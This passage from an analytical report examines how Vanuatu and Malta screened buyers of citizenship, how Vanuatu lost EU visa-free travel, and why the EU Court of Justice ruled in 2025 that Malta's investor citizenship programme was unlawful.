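Since March 2023 the police and the immigration service have screened applicants alongside the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU). The three bodies have 14 days to screen an applicant, or 30 if they need more time. The Citizenship Commission, which grants citizenship, must then decide within three months, but usually takes less. Harvey Law Corporation, which advises applicants, expects FIU clearance in two to three weeks and final approval about a month later, with most of that month spent clearing the payment through the central bank.

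In January 2025 the FIU told agents to send it a passport copy, a police clearance, a notarised CV and a payment receipt for each client. It had assigned two staff to the checks, according to the notice reprinted in Best Citizenships' *Vanuatu Implements Changes to FIU Due Diligence*. RNZ (2026) reported that about 2,000 foreigners became citizens in 2025. If those two people did all the work, each cleared about four applicants per working day on average.

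### The people approved in 2020

In July 2021 The Guardian published an investigation of Vanuatu's buyers. It had used freedom of information laws to obtain documents listing the name and nationality of everyone who received a passport through two of the schemes in 2020 and January 2021. This gave it more to work from than reporters had in Dominica, where the gazettes gave only names. The Guardian searched court records, electoral rolls, death records and social media, and confirmed the identities of dozens of people, according to the copy of its main article in PINA's *Citizenship for sale*.

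Vanuatu issued roughly 2,200 passports through the two schemes in 2020, about 1,200 of them to Chinese nationals. Nigerians, Russians, Lebanese, Iranians, Libyans, Syrians and Afghans were the next largest groups. The process typically took just over a month, and buyers did not have to visit the country. The Guardian's report, as carried by Loop Vanuatu, did not accuse the people it named of applying for improper reasons.

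The buyers included a former member of an Australian motorcycle gang and two South African cryptocurrency entrepreneurs. In another case, administrators handling an Australian insolvency found four payments, together worth more than A$1 million, that referred to "Vanuatu Passports". The Guardian did not find one of the businessmen concerned on the government's list, but a company director named in the administrators' report had become a citizen in May 2020, according to PINA's *Ex-bikie and missing property magnate among Australian names granted Vanuatu citizenship*. If company money paid for someone's citizenship, a proper check on the source of funds should have raised the question of whose money it was.

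The industry answered that The Guardian had started with more than 2,000 names and found a handful of doubtful ones. IMI Daily's *From List of 2,000+ Names, Journalists Uncover Handful of Questionable Vanuatu Cases* reported that in most of those cases the allegations surfaced only after Vanuatu had approved the buyer. St-Hilaire, in *More Feelings Than Facts*, argued that the investigation did not support the claim that Vanuatu accepted criminals. The point about timing is fair, but the small number of cases is less reassuring, because The Guardian identified only dozens of the buyers and nobody knows what a search on the rest would have found.

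Vanuatu cannot argue that the allegations against Atul and Rajesh Gupta emerged only after it made them citizens. The businessmen allegedly used bribes to win state contracts in South Africa during Jacob Zuma's presidency, from 2009 to 2018. They became citizens of Vanuatu in 2019 "upon declaring their innocence", according to OCCRP's *Gupta Brothers Confirmed to Hold Vanuatu Citizenship*. The declaration implies that officials knew of the allegations and accepted the brothers' word.

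### Andrew Tate and Lalit Modi

Vanuatu granted citizenship to Andrew Tate, an online influencer who calls himself a misogynist, in December 2022. Romanian police arrested him the same month on charges including rape and human trafficking. Stoakes (2025) reported in *Influencer Andrew Tate got Vanuatu passport around time of arrest* that his name was on official citizenship lists, which the publication Intelligence Online obtained and shared with OCCRP. By June 2025 he also faced charges in Britain. He denies any wrongdoing.

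It is unclear when Andrew Tate applied. But Stoakes, McGarry and colleagues report in *Alleged Rapist Influencer Andrew Tate Got Vanuatu Passport* that he was already under a high-profile investigation in Romania when Vanuatu approved him. A press search at the time should have found it. NDTV's *Andrew Tate Got 'Golden Passport' From Vanuatu During Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Vanuatu then issued the passport in January 2023, while he was in pre-trial detention. Officials could have checked him again before printing it.

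The government at first promised action, and a spokesman told reporters that it was "definitely looking into" Tate's citizenship (the BBC's *Vanuatu looks into revoking Andrew Tate's golden passport*). The chairman of the Citizenship Commission, Charles Maniel, replied that the commission could not revoke anyone's citizenship until a court had proved the allegations (RNZ's *Vanuatu Citizenship Office hits back at Tate report* (2025)). A review then concluded that Interpol and the United Kingdom had cleared Tate in December 2022, and the government decided to take no further action (IMI Daily's *“No Further Actions,” Vanuatu Has no Plans to Revoke Andrew Tate’s Citizenship*).

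Neither clearance was likely to pick up the Romanian case. Police ask Interpol for help when they do not know where a suspect is, and Romania had little need to search for Tate because he was living there. The British clearance was presumably a police certificate, which would cover his record in Britain. Dan McGarry, an OCCRP editor who worked on the story, told RNZ in *Influencer not disqualified from Vanuatu 'golden passport' due to no conviction* (2025) that the lack of a conviction meant Tate was not disqualified. If so, the screeners may have applied Vanuatu's rules correctly, and the rules were at fault.

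Lalit Modi (not Choksi's nephew, Nirav Modi) used to run the Indian Premier League, a lucrative cricket competition. According to *Vanuatu is scrambling to cancel the citizenship of fugitive Indian ex-IPL boss* (Jose and Lowonbu, 2025), he has lived in Britain since 2010, when he was accused of rigging bids and taking kickbacks. The accusations had therefore been public for years before Vanuatu issued his passport.

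On 10 March 2025 Vanuatu's prime minister, Jotham Napat, ordered the Citizenship Commission to cancel Lalit Modi's passport. In *Prime Minister orders cancellation of passport* (2025), published by his office, Napat said that background checks, including an Interpol search, had shown no convictions. He had learned only in the previous 24 hours that Interpol had twice rejected Indian requests for an alert on Modi because they lacked judicial evidence. An alert would have led Vanuatu to refuse Modi's application automatically, according to Deccan Herald's *Vanuatu PM orders cancellation of Lalit Modi's passport* (2025).

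This was a weak reason to cancel a passport. Interpol's refusals showed that India was pursuing Modi, but also that India had not persuaded Interpol. A source told Deccan Herald that India's High Commission in Wellington had made clear to Napat's office that it expected a revocation, which may explain why Napat acted so quickly. Eight days after the order, the Citizenship Commission was still establishing the facts behind the allegations, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *Update on cancellation of citizenship for Indian national* (2025).

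In both cases, officials treated a clean Interpol search as sufficient proof of good character. The prime minister moved against Modi within a day, before anyone had proved the accusations in court, but officials left Tate alone, citing the lack of a proven case.

### The European Commission's evidence

The European Commission began examining Vanuatu's schemes in 2017. It warned the government in October 2017, November 2019, June 2020 and March 2021 that Vanuatu's citizens might need visas again. Vanuatu had issued more than 10,500 passports to investors by March 2021 and had rejected only one application by the end of 2020, according to figures from its passport office in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/693* (2022).

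Vanuatu later supplied other figures, and they do not agree with each other.

| Date supplied | Period | Volume | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2015 to August 2020 | About 4,000 successful applications | 1, and 15 later revocations |
| January 2022 | 2015 to 2021 | 14,504 applications, 13,489 grants | 1,015, including revocations |
| October 2023 | 2021 to 2023 | 401 successful applicants | Not given |
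| March 2024 | 2021 to 2023 | 3,060 applications | 31 |

Some of the gaps may come from counting a family as one application in one year and as several people in another, but that cannot turn one refusal into a thousand. The European Commission also miscalculated the 2022 refusal rate. It reported about 9.6 per cent, apparently by dividing refusals by passports issued, when 7 per cent of all applications were refused. For 2022 and 2023 Vanuatu reported 27 refusals out of 1,988 applications, or 1.4 per cent.

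The industry has a serious objection to using these rates. By the time a file reaches the Citizenship Commission, the applicant has already passed checks by the FIU and the National Bank of Vanuatu. Anyone who fails earlier never appears as a refusal, so a low rate at the last stage is normal, according to IMI Daily's *4 Ways in Which Brussels Is Unfairly Harming Vanuatu’s Citizenship by Investment*. This could be right. Vanuatu could prove it by publishing how many people the FIU turned away. It had every reason to give the European Commission a clear count during years of talks, but it sent the figures in the table instead.

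The findings about Interpol are harder to dismiss. In July 2019 the European Commission learned that Vanuatu had given citizenship to people listed in Interpol's databases, after assuring the EU that it screened for security risks. Vanuatu's officials had also failed to notice that some applicants submitted forged certificates of a clean criminal record. The same opinion piece in IMI Daily calls the Interpol listings a red herring. A listing does not prove guilt, and the Commission has not published the names, the number of people or the reasons for the listings. But the listings existed when Vanuatu made its decisions, so the screeners either missed or ignored them.

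The forgeries show the risk of short deadlines. An agent's website, which the European Commission cited, promised citizenship in 14 to 45 days. Detecting a false police certificate generally requires asking the police force that supposedly issued it, but Vanuatu did not exchange information with applicants' home countries. It still did not do so in 2024, after extending the screening period, and extra time makes little difference without such checks.

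Vanuatu also accepted applicants whom other sellers turn away. Between 2015 and 2021 its successful applicants included 6,628 Chinese, almost half the total, along with 276 Syrians, 154 Iranians and 74 Yemenis. The European Commission noted that other programmes typically exclude Iranians and Afghans. In its 2024 report, the Commission also counted 88 citizens of the Republic of Korea among buyers from restricted countries, apparently confusing South Korea with North Korea.

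Vanuatu's law allows applicants from restricted countries if they have lived elsewhere for five years and have permanent residence abroad, but officials must establish this from documents they have no good way of verifying.

Vanuatu kept accepting Russians after the invasion of Ukraine, and 237 applied in 2023. On 9 March 2026 a compliance manager at the Citizenship Office told agents that Russians and Sudanese could no longer apply, according to IMI Daily's *Vanuatu Bans Russians and Sudanese From CBI Program*. The Citizenship Commission withdrew the memo two days later and blamed a clerical error, as IMI Daily's *Vanuatu Reverses Russia Ban, Calls Original Memo a “Clerical Error”* reported.

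### From partial suspension to permanent removal

From 28 May 2015, citizens of Vanuatu could visit the Schengen area, the group of European countries with no routine checks at their shared borders, without a visa for up to 90 days in any 180-day period. The exemption was based on an agreement between the EU and Vanuatu and on the EU's own list of visa-free countries, so the EU had to act on both to end it.

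| Legal act | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Council Decision 2022/366 | Adopted 3 March 2022 | Suspended the agreement from 4 May 2022 for ordinary passports issued since 25 May 2015 |
| Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/693 | Adopted 27 April 2022 | Suspended the exemption in EU law for the same passports until 3 February 2023 |
| Council Decision 2022/2198 | Adopted 8 November 2022 | Suspended the whole agreement from 4 February 2023 |
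| Commission Delegated Regulation 2023/222 | Adopted 1 December 2022 | Suspended the exemption for all citizens until 3 August 2024 |
| Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/2059 | Published 2 August 2024 | Extended that suspension until 3 February 2025 |
| Regulation 2025/11 | Signed 19 December 2024 | Moved Vanuatu to the list of countries whose citizens need visas |

The European Commission proposed the first step in January 2022, in a press release that WiredGov reprinted as *Commission proposes partial suspension of visa waiver agreement with Vanuatu*. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the partial suspension of the application of the Agreement* (2022) cited the very low refusal rate and the Interpol listings. Vanuatu does not mark the passports it sells, so the EU could not single them out. The partial suspension therefore covered every ordinary passport issued since sales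 took off, including those of people born in Vanuatu.

Talks opened on 12 May 2022. The European Commission offered monthly technical meetings, but over the following months Vanuatu sent it nothing about possible reforms. The Council of the EU's *Vanuatu* (2022) gave this as a reason for fully suspending the agreement. Four meetings followed between February 2023 and April 2024. The Commission complained of slow replies, and Vanuatu took more than three months to answer a list of questions it was supposed to answer within one month.

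The European Parliament voted to remove Vanuatu permanently from the EU's visa-free list on 27 November 2024, by 627 votes to 6 with 37 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2024). The new regulation took effect on 3 February 2025, the day the temporary suspension was due to expire. Paulo Cunha, the member of parliament responsible for the file, noted in IMI Daily's *EU Parliament Votes to Permanently End Vanuatu’s Schengen Visa Waiver* that the EU had never before taken a country off the list.

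In an interview for IMI Daily's *Vanuatu Appoints CS Global, FACT as International Partners*, the law professor Kochenov accepted that the EU may impose visas on whomever it likes, but objected to its using that power to influence how a state on the other side of the world chooses its citizens. The European Commission had demanded both residence and that officials check for forged police records. His argument has more force against the first demand than the second. The Commission later proposed making the sale of citizenship itself a ground for suspending visa-free travel, and the EU has since adopted the proposal.

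### What Vanuatu changed

Vanuatu began its reforms before it lost the visa waiver. In 2021 it stopped letting dual citizens register a change of name, which agents had advertised as a benefit of buying. Vanuatu told the European Commission that it had no records of name changes registered before 2019, so the ban came too late to trace earlier buyers. In January 2022 it announced an outside partner, FACT, and planned to vet everyone approved since 2015. Two years later the Commission found no sign that Vanuatu used international vetting firms, and no system for reviewing the more than 10,000 passports already issued.

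The 2023 law, which brought in the police and the immigration service, also automatically barred applicants listed by Interpol. *Regulation (EU) 2025/11* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) acknowledged that this appeared to reduce the risk of approving people on Interpol's lists. The EU still wanted interviews, some physical presence in Vanuatu and a way to verify foreign documents, but Vanuatu had introduced none of these.

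The Parliament of Vanuatu's *Bill for the Citizenship (Amendment) Act* (2025) would go further. It would require the Citizenship Commission to set aside any application on which the FIU had reported "adverse information", and the applicant could reapply only after being cleared. That rule might have stopped Tate, who had plenty of adverse press but no Interpol listing that Vanuatu knew of. The bill would also make the Commission independent of outside direction, apart from the government's general policy. That independence is hard to reconcile with a prime minister ordering the Commission to cancel one man's passport.

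In March 2025 the Citizenship Commission began sending invoices through the treasury to close loopholes that it thought had allowed corruption (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *Enhanced financial integration for all citizenship applications* (2025)). A government spokesman said he had been told that no receipts had been issued for much of the money reaching the treasury (IFC Review's *Vanuatu government introduces changes to 'Citizenship by Investment program'* (2025)). The government also suspended one of the schemes, the Capital Investment Immigration Plan, that March (IMI Daily's *Vanuatu raises CIIP investment amounts* (2025)).

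A commission of inquiry, set up in February 2023 to investigate wrongdoing in the schemes, gave its report to the justice minister in mid-2025. In February 2026 the cabinet told agencies to carry out the recommendations in the report's first part. According to *Vanuatu CBI Revenue Higher Than Ever Despite Loss of Visa-Free Europe* (Abbas, 2026), opposition politicians have pressed for the whole report to be published. Until it is, outsiders have little evidence of whether officials took bribes or simply worked too fast.

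### Sales after the loss of the waiver

Vanuatu's income from citizenship fell from 10.2 per cent of GDP in 2021 to 5.3 per cent in 2022, when the EU first suspended visa-free travel, and was 5.5 per cent in 2023. The European Commission attributes the fall to the suspension. The timing supports that, as does the fact that agents had sold the passport as a way into Europe.

Income from citizenship sales then recovered, rising from 21.8 per cent of government revenue in the first nine months of 2024 to 30.4 per cent in the same months of 2025. In cash terms it grew by 80 per cent between those periods, according to Vanuatu Business Review's *Vanuatu's 2026 Rebound*. In the first half of 2026 the schemes raised VT11.4 billion (US$95.5 million), about 39 per cent of revenue excluding donor funds and more than value-added tax. Britain had meanwhile imposed its own visa requirement, so the passport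 was less useful for travel than at any time since the boom began.

Abbas projects a record US$191 million for 2026 by doubling the half-year figure. That may be too high, because sales appear to have slowed after the middle of 2025. The Vanuatu Ministry of Finance and Economic Management's *2026 Final Budget Speech* put citizenship sales at VT10.4 billion by the middle of that year, and Abbas gives VT11.7 billion for the first nine months. If both figures count the same thing, sales brought in only about VT1.4 billion in the third quarter, and sales in the first half of 2026 were about 10 per cent higher than in the first half of 2025.

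Some of the growth may also come from bookkeeping, because Treasury invoices would capture payments that officials had previously failed to record. IMF staff worried instead that the government might be counting invoices nobody had yet paid, and wanted someone to compare the invoices with the payments. The IMF has published nothing since that settles the question.

Even so, about 2,000 people became citizens in 2025 without gaining visa-free entry to the EU or Britain. Manpreet Kataria, who runs an immigration firm, told Abbas that clients now want a second passport within weeks as a "Plan B" rather than wait most of a year. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the sales partly support his claim. Price may also matter, since Vanuatu still charges well below the Caribbean minimum.

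The EU's threat to withdraw the waiver gave Vanuatu a reason to screen its buyers more carefully, though the government did little at the time. Kataria observed that the EU now has nothing left to withdraw. It could still offer to restore visa-free travel in return for better checks, but Vanuatu would have to weigh that against the record income it reports from selling citizenship quickly.

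## Malta's stricter checks and the EU court ruling

Malta charged several times as much for citizenship as Vanuatu, made buyers wait at least a year and had two foreign firms investigate each application. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, nevertheless ruled on 29 April 2025 that Malta could not sell citizenship, however carefully it checked the buyers. Malta ended its programme three months later.

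### What Malta sold

Malta opened its Individual Investor Programme in 2014 and closed it to new buyers in August 2020. That November, it launched a second programme, which granted citizenship for "exceptional services by direct investment", so the law now treated the buyer's money as a service to the country.

The table compares the two programmes. The €650,000 contribution figure comes from the European Student Think Tank's *Is EU Citizenship for Sale or for Keeps* (2025). The other figures come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *European Commission v Republic of Malta* (2025) and from the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the programmes' regulator, the Office of the Regulator Granting of Citizenship by Exceptional Merit.

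| | 2014 programme | 2020 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the state | €650,000 | €600,000 after three years' residence, or €750,000 after one |
| Home in Malta, kept for five years | Bought for at least €350,000 or rented for at least €16,000 a year | Bought for at least €700,000 or rented for at least €16,000 a year |
| Other spending | €150,000 in Maltese shares, bonds or similar | €10,000 donation to a charity or similar body |
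| Limit on main applicants | 1,800 | 400 a year and 1,500 in all |
| New citizens by the end of 2024, including families | 5,323 | 829 |

Of the 173 main applicants who became citizens under the second programme in 2024, 169 rented a home and four bought one. By renting, someone who applied alone and wanted citizenship quickly could become an EU citizen for about €840,000 before fees: €750,000 to the state, €80,000 in rent and a €10,000 donation.

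Malta depended on this money far less than Dominica did. Contributions came to €165.8 million in 2024, less than 1 per cent of Malta's GDP. But the Community Malta Agency, which vetted the buyers, received €23 million of the contributions distributed that year, or 15 per cent. Because buyers paid nearly all of their contribution after approval, the agency had a financial interest in approving them, even though the Maltese state could easily afford to refuse them.

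### How Malta checked a buyer

Under the 2020 rules, the buyer first hired an authorised agent, who had to be a lawyer, accountant, auditor or financial adviser. The agent obtained a Maltese residence card for the buyer and then filed an "eligibility application" within 12 months. The buyer paid €15,000 for due diligence on himself, €10,000 for each family member and €15,000 for anyone else helping to pay. Because it charged for checks on outside funders, Malta at least asked whose money it was, which some other sellers had failed to do.

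The agency checked the forms, searched international databases and asked the Maltese police for clearance. It could also demand a clean police certificate from every country where the applicant had lived for at least six months in the past ten years. At least two international firms, working separately, then investigated the applicant's identity, businesses, reputation and source of funds. The agency compared their reports, scored the risks on a standard matrix and sent its findings to the minister, who decided whether the applicant was eligible.

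Approval at this stage only allowed the buyer to apply for citizenship after the residence period. The agency then updated its checks and the minister decided again. Buyers who had waited three years had to supply fresh police certificates and new evidence about their money. Those who had paid an extra €150,000 to wait only one year mainly had to swear that nothing had changed.

Malta refused to take applications from citizens of ten countries, including Iran, Syria and Venezuela, and suspended those from Russians and Belarusians on 2 March 2022. The 2014 rules gave the agency 120 days to decide, but it missed that deadline in most cases.

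### What the refusal rates show

Malta approved 1,634 applications under the 2014 programme and did not approve 662, or 29 per cent of those it decided. The share not approved was 14 per cent in 2016 and about a third in 2018, 2019 and 2020. It rose to more than half in 2021 and 2022, after the programme had closed to new buyers, perhaps because the agency had left its hardest files until last. Under the 2020 programme, the agency did not approve 49 of the 213 eligibility applications it decided in 2024, or 23 per cent.

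These rates are far above the 1.4 per cent that Vanuatu reported for 2022 and 2023, but Malta's figures combine refusals with withdrawals. Some applicants probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, while others may have changed their minds or run out of money. The regulator's report does not separate refusals from withdrawals, so the true refusal rate could be much lower. It also does not give reasons for individual refusals. Still, in 2024 the agency reported 16 cases of suspected money laundering to Malta's financial intelligence unit, which suggests its staff were finding serious problems.

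The regulator's approval is weaker evidence. His office reviewed every closed file, but only after the minister had decided. In ten years it never disagreed with an outcome, and it rejected all 74 complaints and requests for review that it investigated. That record is consistent with an agency that made no mistakes, but also with a regulator who mostly checked that the paperwork was complete. The problems he described in the 2024 files were missing documents. Five files, for example, lacked the buyer's promise to keep a home for five years.

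He was also poorly informed about buyers whose citizenship was revoked. In the foreword to his report, dated October 2025, he wrote that Malta had revoked the citizenship of six investors or family members and was close to revoking that of four more. Later in the report he complained that the agency had never notified his office of any revocation.

### The Passport Papers

In April 2021 journalists published the Passport Papers, an investigation based on thousands of leaked emails from Henley & Partners, the firm Malta had hired to run and promote the 2014 programme. The Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation, named after the murdered Maltese journalist, worked on the investigation with The Guardian, the Dossier Centre and five Maltese news organisations (BBC News' *Malta golden passports*). Russians were the largest group of applicants in the data, followed by Saudis and Chinese (IJ4EU's *Passport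 Papers*).

In 2014 Malta promised the European Commission that buyers would be resident for 12 months. The foundation reported in *Newspaper subscriptions and six-hour visits to Malta* (2021) that applicants in the leaked files spent an average of 16 days in the country while applying, and half spent no more than 14. Many of them rented homes that stood empty. Jonathan Cardona, who ran the programme for the government, had said that "a number of days" in Malta was enough to meet the requirement.

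Malta also asked buyers to show that they had formed ties to the country. They wrote a letter describing their plans there and later sent proof that they had carried them out. The newspaper subscriptions mentioned in the foundation's title suggest how slight these ties could be. Henley & Partners denied any systematic problems.

The emails came from one firm and may not represent every buyer, but the regulator's published account of his checks supports the main finding. To test whether someone had lived in Malta for a year, his staff compared the date on the residence card with the date of the oath of allegiance. A buyer who flew in for the card and came back a year later for the oath would have passed.

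The time a buyer spends in Malta matters for screening as well as for the question of belonging. If he visits for only two weeks, landlords, banks and officials have little chance to notice if he is not who he claims to be, so the state must rely almost entirely on documents and outside investigators.

### A money launderer and a spyware executive

Semen Kuksov and his father, a former Russian oil executive, became Maltese citizens in early 2022, weeks before Malta barred Russian applicants, according to IMI Daily's *Malta “Seriously Considering” Revoking Investor’s Citizenship Following Money Laundering Conviction*. From July 2022, the son played a leading part in a London gang that laundered more than £12 million in criminal cash. He pleaded guilty, and a British court sentenced him on 1 February 2024 to five years and seven months in prison (Crown Prosecution Service's *Men jailed for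 laundering more than £12m of criminal cash*).

According to those dates, his known crimes began after Malta had made him a citizen, and OCCRP also reported that he started soon afterwards. More thorough research in 2021 would have found nothing about them unless he already had contacts in the gang. He was only about 21, so he had little past to investigate.

If Malta had required three more years of residence before the oath, Semen Kuksov would have been a convicted prisoner by the time he was due to take it. After the conviction, Malta could only revoke his citizenship. It was still considering this in April 2024, had begun the process by that December and finished it about three years after he bought the citizenship, according to MaltaToday's *Government revokes Maltese citizenship of Russian money launderer Semen Kuksov*. Malta needed no new evidence during this time, because he had already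 admitted the crimes.

The second man is an Israeli former intelligence officer who runs a spyware company. The United States sanctioned him on 5 March 2024 for his part in developing and distributing the software. Malta began revoking his citizenship almost immediately (Ministry for Home Affairs, Security and Employment, *Deprivation of Maltese Citizenship*, 2024). The regulator described the case in his review of press coverage of the two programmes, but did not name the man or say when he became a citizen.

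A search of the American list before March 2024 would not have found him. His business could still have counted against him, because vetting firms research an applicant's companies and Malta could reject anyone whose affairs might bring it into disrepute. If newspapers had already linked his company to abuses when he applied, the agency either missed the reports or decided that they did not matter. If the reports came later, it had no obvious reason to refuse a man in a lawful trade. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the date of the grant.

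Malta has not always acted so fast. It moved to revoke the citizenship of another buyer, Mustafa Abdel-Wadood, about a month after he pleaded guilty in the United States to misappropriating funds. At the time, officials would not say whether they would act against Liu Zhongtian, a Chinese billionaire whom American prosecutors had indicted over unpaid tariffs (MaltaToday's *Malta to start process to strip citizenship off fraudster*). Waiting for a verdict is defensible because an indictment does not prove guilt, but Malta started proceedings against the spyware executive over a foreign sanctions listing, without a conviction.

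The six completed revocations equal about one for every 1,000 people who became citizens under the two programmes, compared with one in 63 in Cyprus. Malta's longer checks may explain some of the difference, and so may Cyprus's review of its old files. In 2024 Malta's regulator re-examined only five files from 2015 to 2017, after press allegations, and found nothing wrong. More cases may emerge. In 2026 Britain's National Crime Agency put another buyer, 23-year-old Alexander Kuksov, on its most-wanted list over alleged money laundering, and the Maltese agency said it was following the case (Italpress' *Billion-euro money laundering, Malta monitors Russian citizen*).

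### The European Commission's case and Malta's defence

The European Commission told Malta in April 2020 that selling EU citizenship could break EU law, and began formal proceedings that October. It took Malta to court on 21 March 2023. By then the 2014 programme had closed, so the case concerned only its replacement.

The Commission relied on two treaty articles. Article 20 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes every national of a member state an EU citizen. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires sincere cooperation, which means that member states must help the EU carry out its tasks and not jeopardise its aims.

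The Commission accepted that each member state decides who its nationals are, but that decision binds all the others. When Malta naturalises someone, he can move to Germany or Spain the next day, and neither country may question whether he is really Maltese. The Commission argued that member states had agreed to this because they trusted one another to give nationality only to people with a genuine link to the country, and that a state abused this trust if it systematically sold nationality to people without such a link.

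The Commission then argued that Malta required no real link. Buyers had to be in Malta only twice, to give biometric data for the residence card and to take the oath. They could pay €150,000 to cut the residence period from three years to one. Ordinary applicants for naturalisation had to live in Malta for the whole of the previous year and for at least four of the six years before that. The Commission added that Malta vetted buyers to find criminals and security risks, not to check for any connection with the country.

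Malta replied that nationality was central to its sovereignty. The member states had declared when they signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 that only the national law of the state concerned would determine whether someone was its national. Malta thought the court should intervene only if a naturalisation policy seriously and systematically violated the EU's basic values. It warned that the Commission would otherwise be able to police every country's citizenship law, and that governments could start challenging one another's laws.

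Malta also denied that it was selling citizenship automatically. Its procedure had 11 steps, and the minister could refuse an applicant who met every condition. Investors had some ties to Malta through their legal residence and spending, and could form more after becoming citizens. Malta also pointed out that the Commission could not say how strong a link would be enough.

### Nottebohm and the genuine link

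The idea of a genuine link comes from a 1955 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman, had lived in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a few weeks after the Second World War began, he became a citizen of Liechtenstein. Liechtenstein waived its three-year residence requirement, and he paid naturalisation fees and agreed to pay a yearly tax. He then went back to Guatemala.

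Guatemala later joined the war against Germany and treated him as an enemy. Its police arrested him in 1943, the United States interned him, and Guatemala took his property. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on his behalf. A state can normally bring such a claim only for its own nationals, so the judges had to decide whether Guatemala was obliged to recognise him as a Liechtenstein national.

The judges rejected Liechtenstein's claim by 11 votes to 3. They looked at where Nottebohm lived, did business and had family, and found a long connection with Guatemala but almost none with Liechtenstein. In their view, nationality should reflect a real attachment between a person and a state, with rights and duties on both sides.

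The judges held only that Guatemala could disregard Nottebohm's Liechtenstein citizenship for the purposes of that claim. They did not strip him of it, and their ruling was much narrower than one forbidding Liechtenstein to grant it.

EU member states cannot ignore one another's grants in this way. In *Micheletti* (1992), Spain had refused to treat a man with Italian and Argentine nationality as Italian because he had last lived in Argentina. The Court of Justice ruled that Spain had to accept his Italian nationality without adding conditions of its own. Malta cited this judgment as proof that EU law had rejected the genuine link requirement. The Commission argued instead that if other member states must accept every Maltese citizen, they need some assurance about how Malta chooses them.

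### The Advocate General sides with Malta

On 4 October 2024, Advocate General Anthony Collins advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the Commission's action. An advocate general publishes an independent opinion before the Court decides an important case, and the judges can reject this advice.

The Commission had accepted that it could win only if EU law required a genuine link, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Maltese Golden Passports*. Collins found no such requirement. In a passage quoted by the Maltese law firm Chetcuti Cauchi, he reasoned that the member states had deliberately kept control of nationality, and that *Nottebohm* did not help the Commission because it merely allows states to withhold recognition.

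The Advocate General also rejected the argument from mutual recognition. In his view, countries accept one another's nationals out of respect for one another's sovereignty, and this does not require their nationality laws to contain any particular rule. The press office of the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised his reasoning in *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-181/23* (2024).

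Some lawyers disagreed at once. Verfassungsblog's *Dismissing the Genuine Link by Disregarding Constitutional Principles* (2024) urged the judges not to follow him. *On Mutual Recognition and the Possibilities of a “Single European Polity”* accepted that automatic recognition implies some EU limits on how states grant nationality, but found few legal texts to support them.

### Why the court ruled against Malta

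The judges agreed with the Commission on grounds that avoided most of Collins's objections. They asked whether Malta was selling citizenship, and did not rely on *Nottebohm* or hold that every new citizen must have a genuine link to the country.

The judges first rejected Malta's claim to lighter scrutiny. The court had long held that governments must respect EU law when they take nationality away, and nothing in the treaties exempted them when they granted it. Malta's decisions affect the whole EU because a Maltese citizen can live anywhere in it, vote in European elections and ask other member states' embassies for help.

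In earlier cases the court had described nationality as a special relationship of solidarity and good faith between a state and its people, with rights and duties on both sides. Member states accept one another's citizens because they trust that this relationship exists. Governments have wide discretion over how to establish it, through residence, family or other criteria. But the judges held that a state plainly disregards the relationship when it grants nationality "essentially" in exchange for payments or investments fixed in advance. Doing so breaks the trust on which EU citizenship depends and violates the duty of sincere cooperation.

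The judges then went through Malta's conditions to see whether the programme fitted that description. Three of the five required buyers to spend set amounts of money. The residence condition did not require buyers to live in Malta, and they could shorten the period by paying more. Malta's ordinary applicants had to live there for years, which showed that the government usually thought actual residence important. Authorised agents had also advertised the right to live, study and work in any of the 27 EU countries, which the judges treated as a sign of what Malta was really selling.

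The judges refused to consider the Passport Papers because the documents concerned the 2014 programme, but they reached the same conclusion about residence from Malta's own explanations of its rules.

Malta's due diligence did not help its case. The judges reasoned that the checks served to exclude people who posed a risk, not to establish whether an applicant's situation justified making him Maltese. The checks reduced the number of people who could buy citizenship, but it was still for sale. The regulator later complained that the judges had failed to appreciate how thorough the vetting was. The judges did not need to decide how thorough it was, because even perfect screening would not have made the programme lawful. The ruling is therefore not evidence that Malta's checks were poor.

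### Was the court right?

O'Neill (2025) points out that this was the first time the court had reviewed a country's naturalisation scheme under EU law and found it unlawful. *No one becomes an EU citizen for gold*, on the EU Migration Law Blog, reports that most scholars accept the result but many are less happy with the reasoning. It asks whether the judges demonstrated their conclusion or simply did what they thought necessary.

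The most serious criticism of the ruling is that the judges never explained why selling nationality destroys trust between governments. I-CONnect's *Commodifying Nationality, Undermining Democracy* makes this point and adds that a government which sold its own citizenship could hardly feel betrayed when Malta did the same. The judges also cited no evidence that any member state had lost confidence in Malta's decisions, and instead inferred the damage to trust from the nature of the sale.

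The ruling also treats similar people differently. Several EU countries give citizenship to descendants of emigrants, including some who have never visited. These people may have no closer ties to the country than investors had to Malta. If solidarity between a state and its citizens is what matters, the judges should have explained why having an ancestor from the country is enough to establish it, but a year of legal residence and a large payment are not.

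Tryfonidou, in *Selling (EU) Citizenship or Exercising Sovereignty*, supports the court's conclusion that the scheme was unlawful. Verfassungsblog's *The EU Free Market Does Not Extend to Citizenship* (2025) calls the judgment carefully reasoned and welcomes it for shutting out corrupt buyers. The best argument for the ruling also applies to honest buyers. Malta kept all the contributions, but most of what it sold was the right to live in 26 other countries, which could not refuse the buyer. A government in that position has a reason to sell more citizenship than the others would accept.

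That argument also partly answers the comparison with emigrants' descendants. A country that recognises them earns little from each additional passport, so it has less reason to hand out other countries' residence rights for profit. The argument does not resolve the complaint that the judges left their reasoning about trust unfinished. It also does not identify where in the treaties the member states gave up the control over nationality that they had reserved in 1992, which was Collins's main point.

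The judgment leaves some room for dispute about other programmes too. A government would not clearly be selling citizenship if it asked for a fixed investment but also required several years of actual residence, or if it naturalised a few entrepreneurs each year without a price list. Because the judges used the word "essentially", courts will have to look at how such a programme works in practice.

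### What changed for buyers

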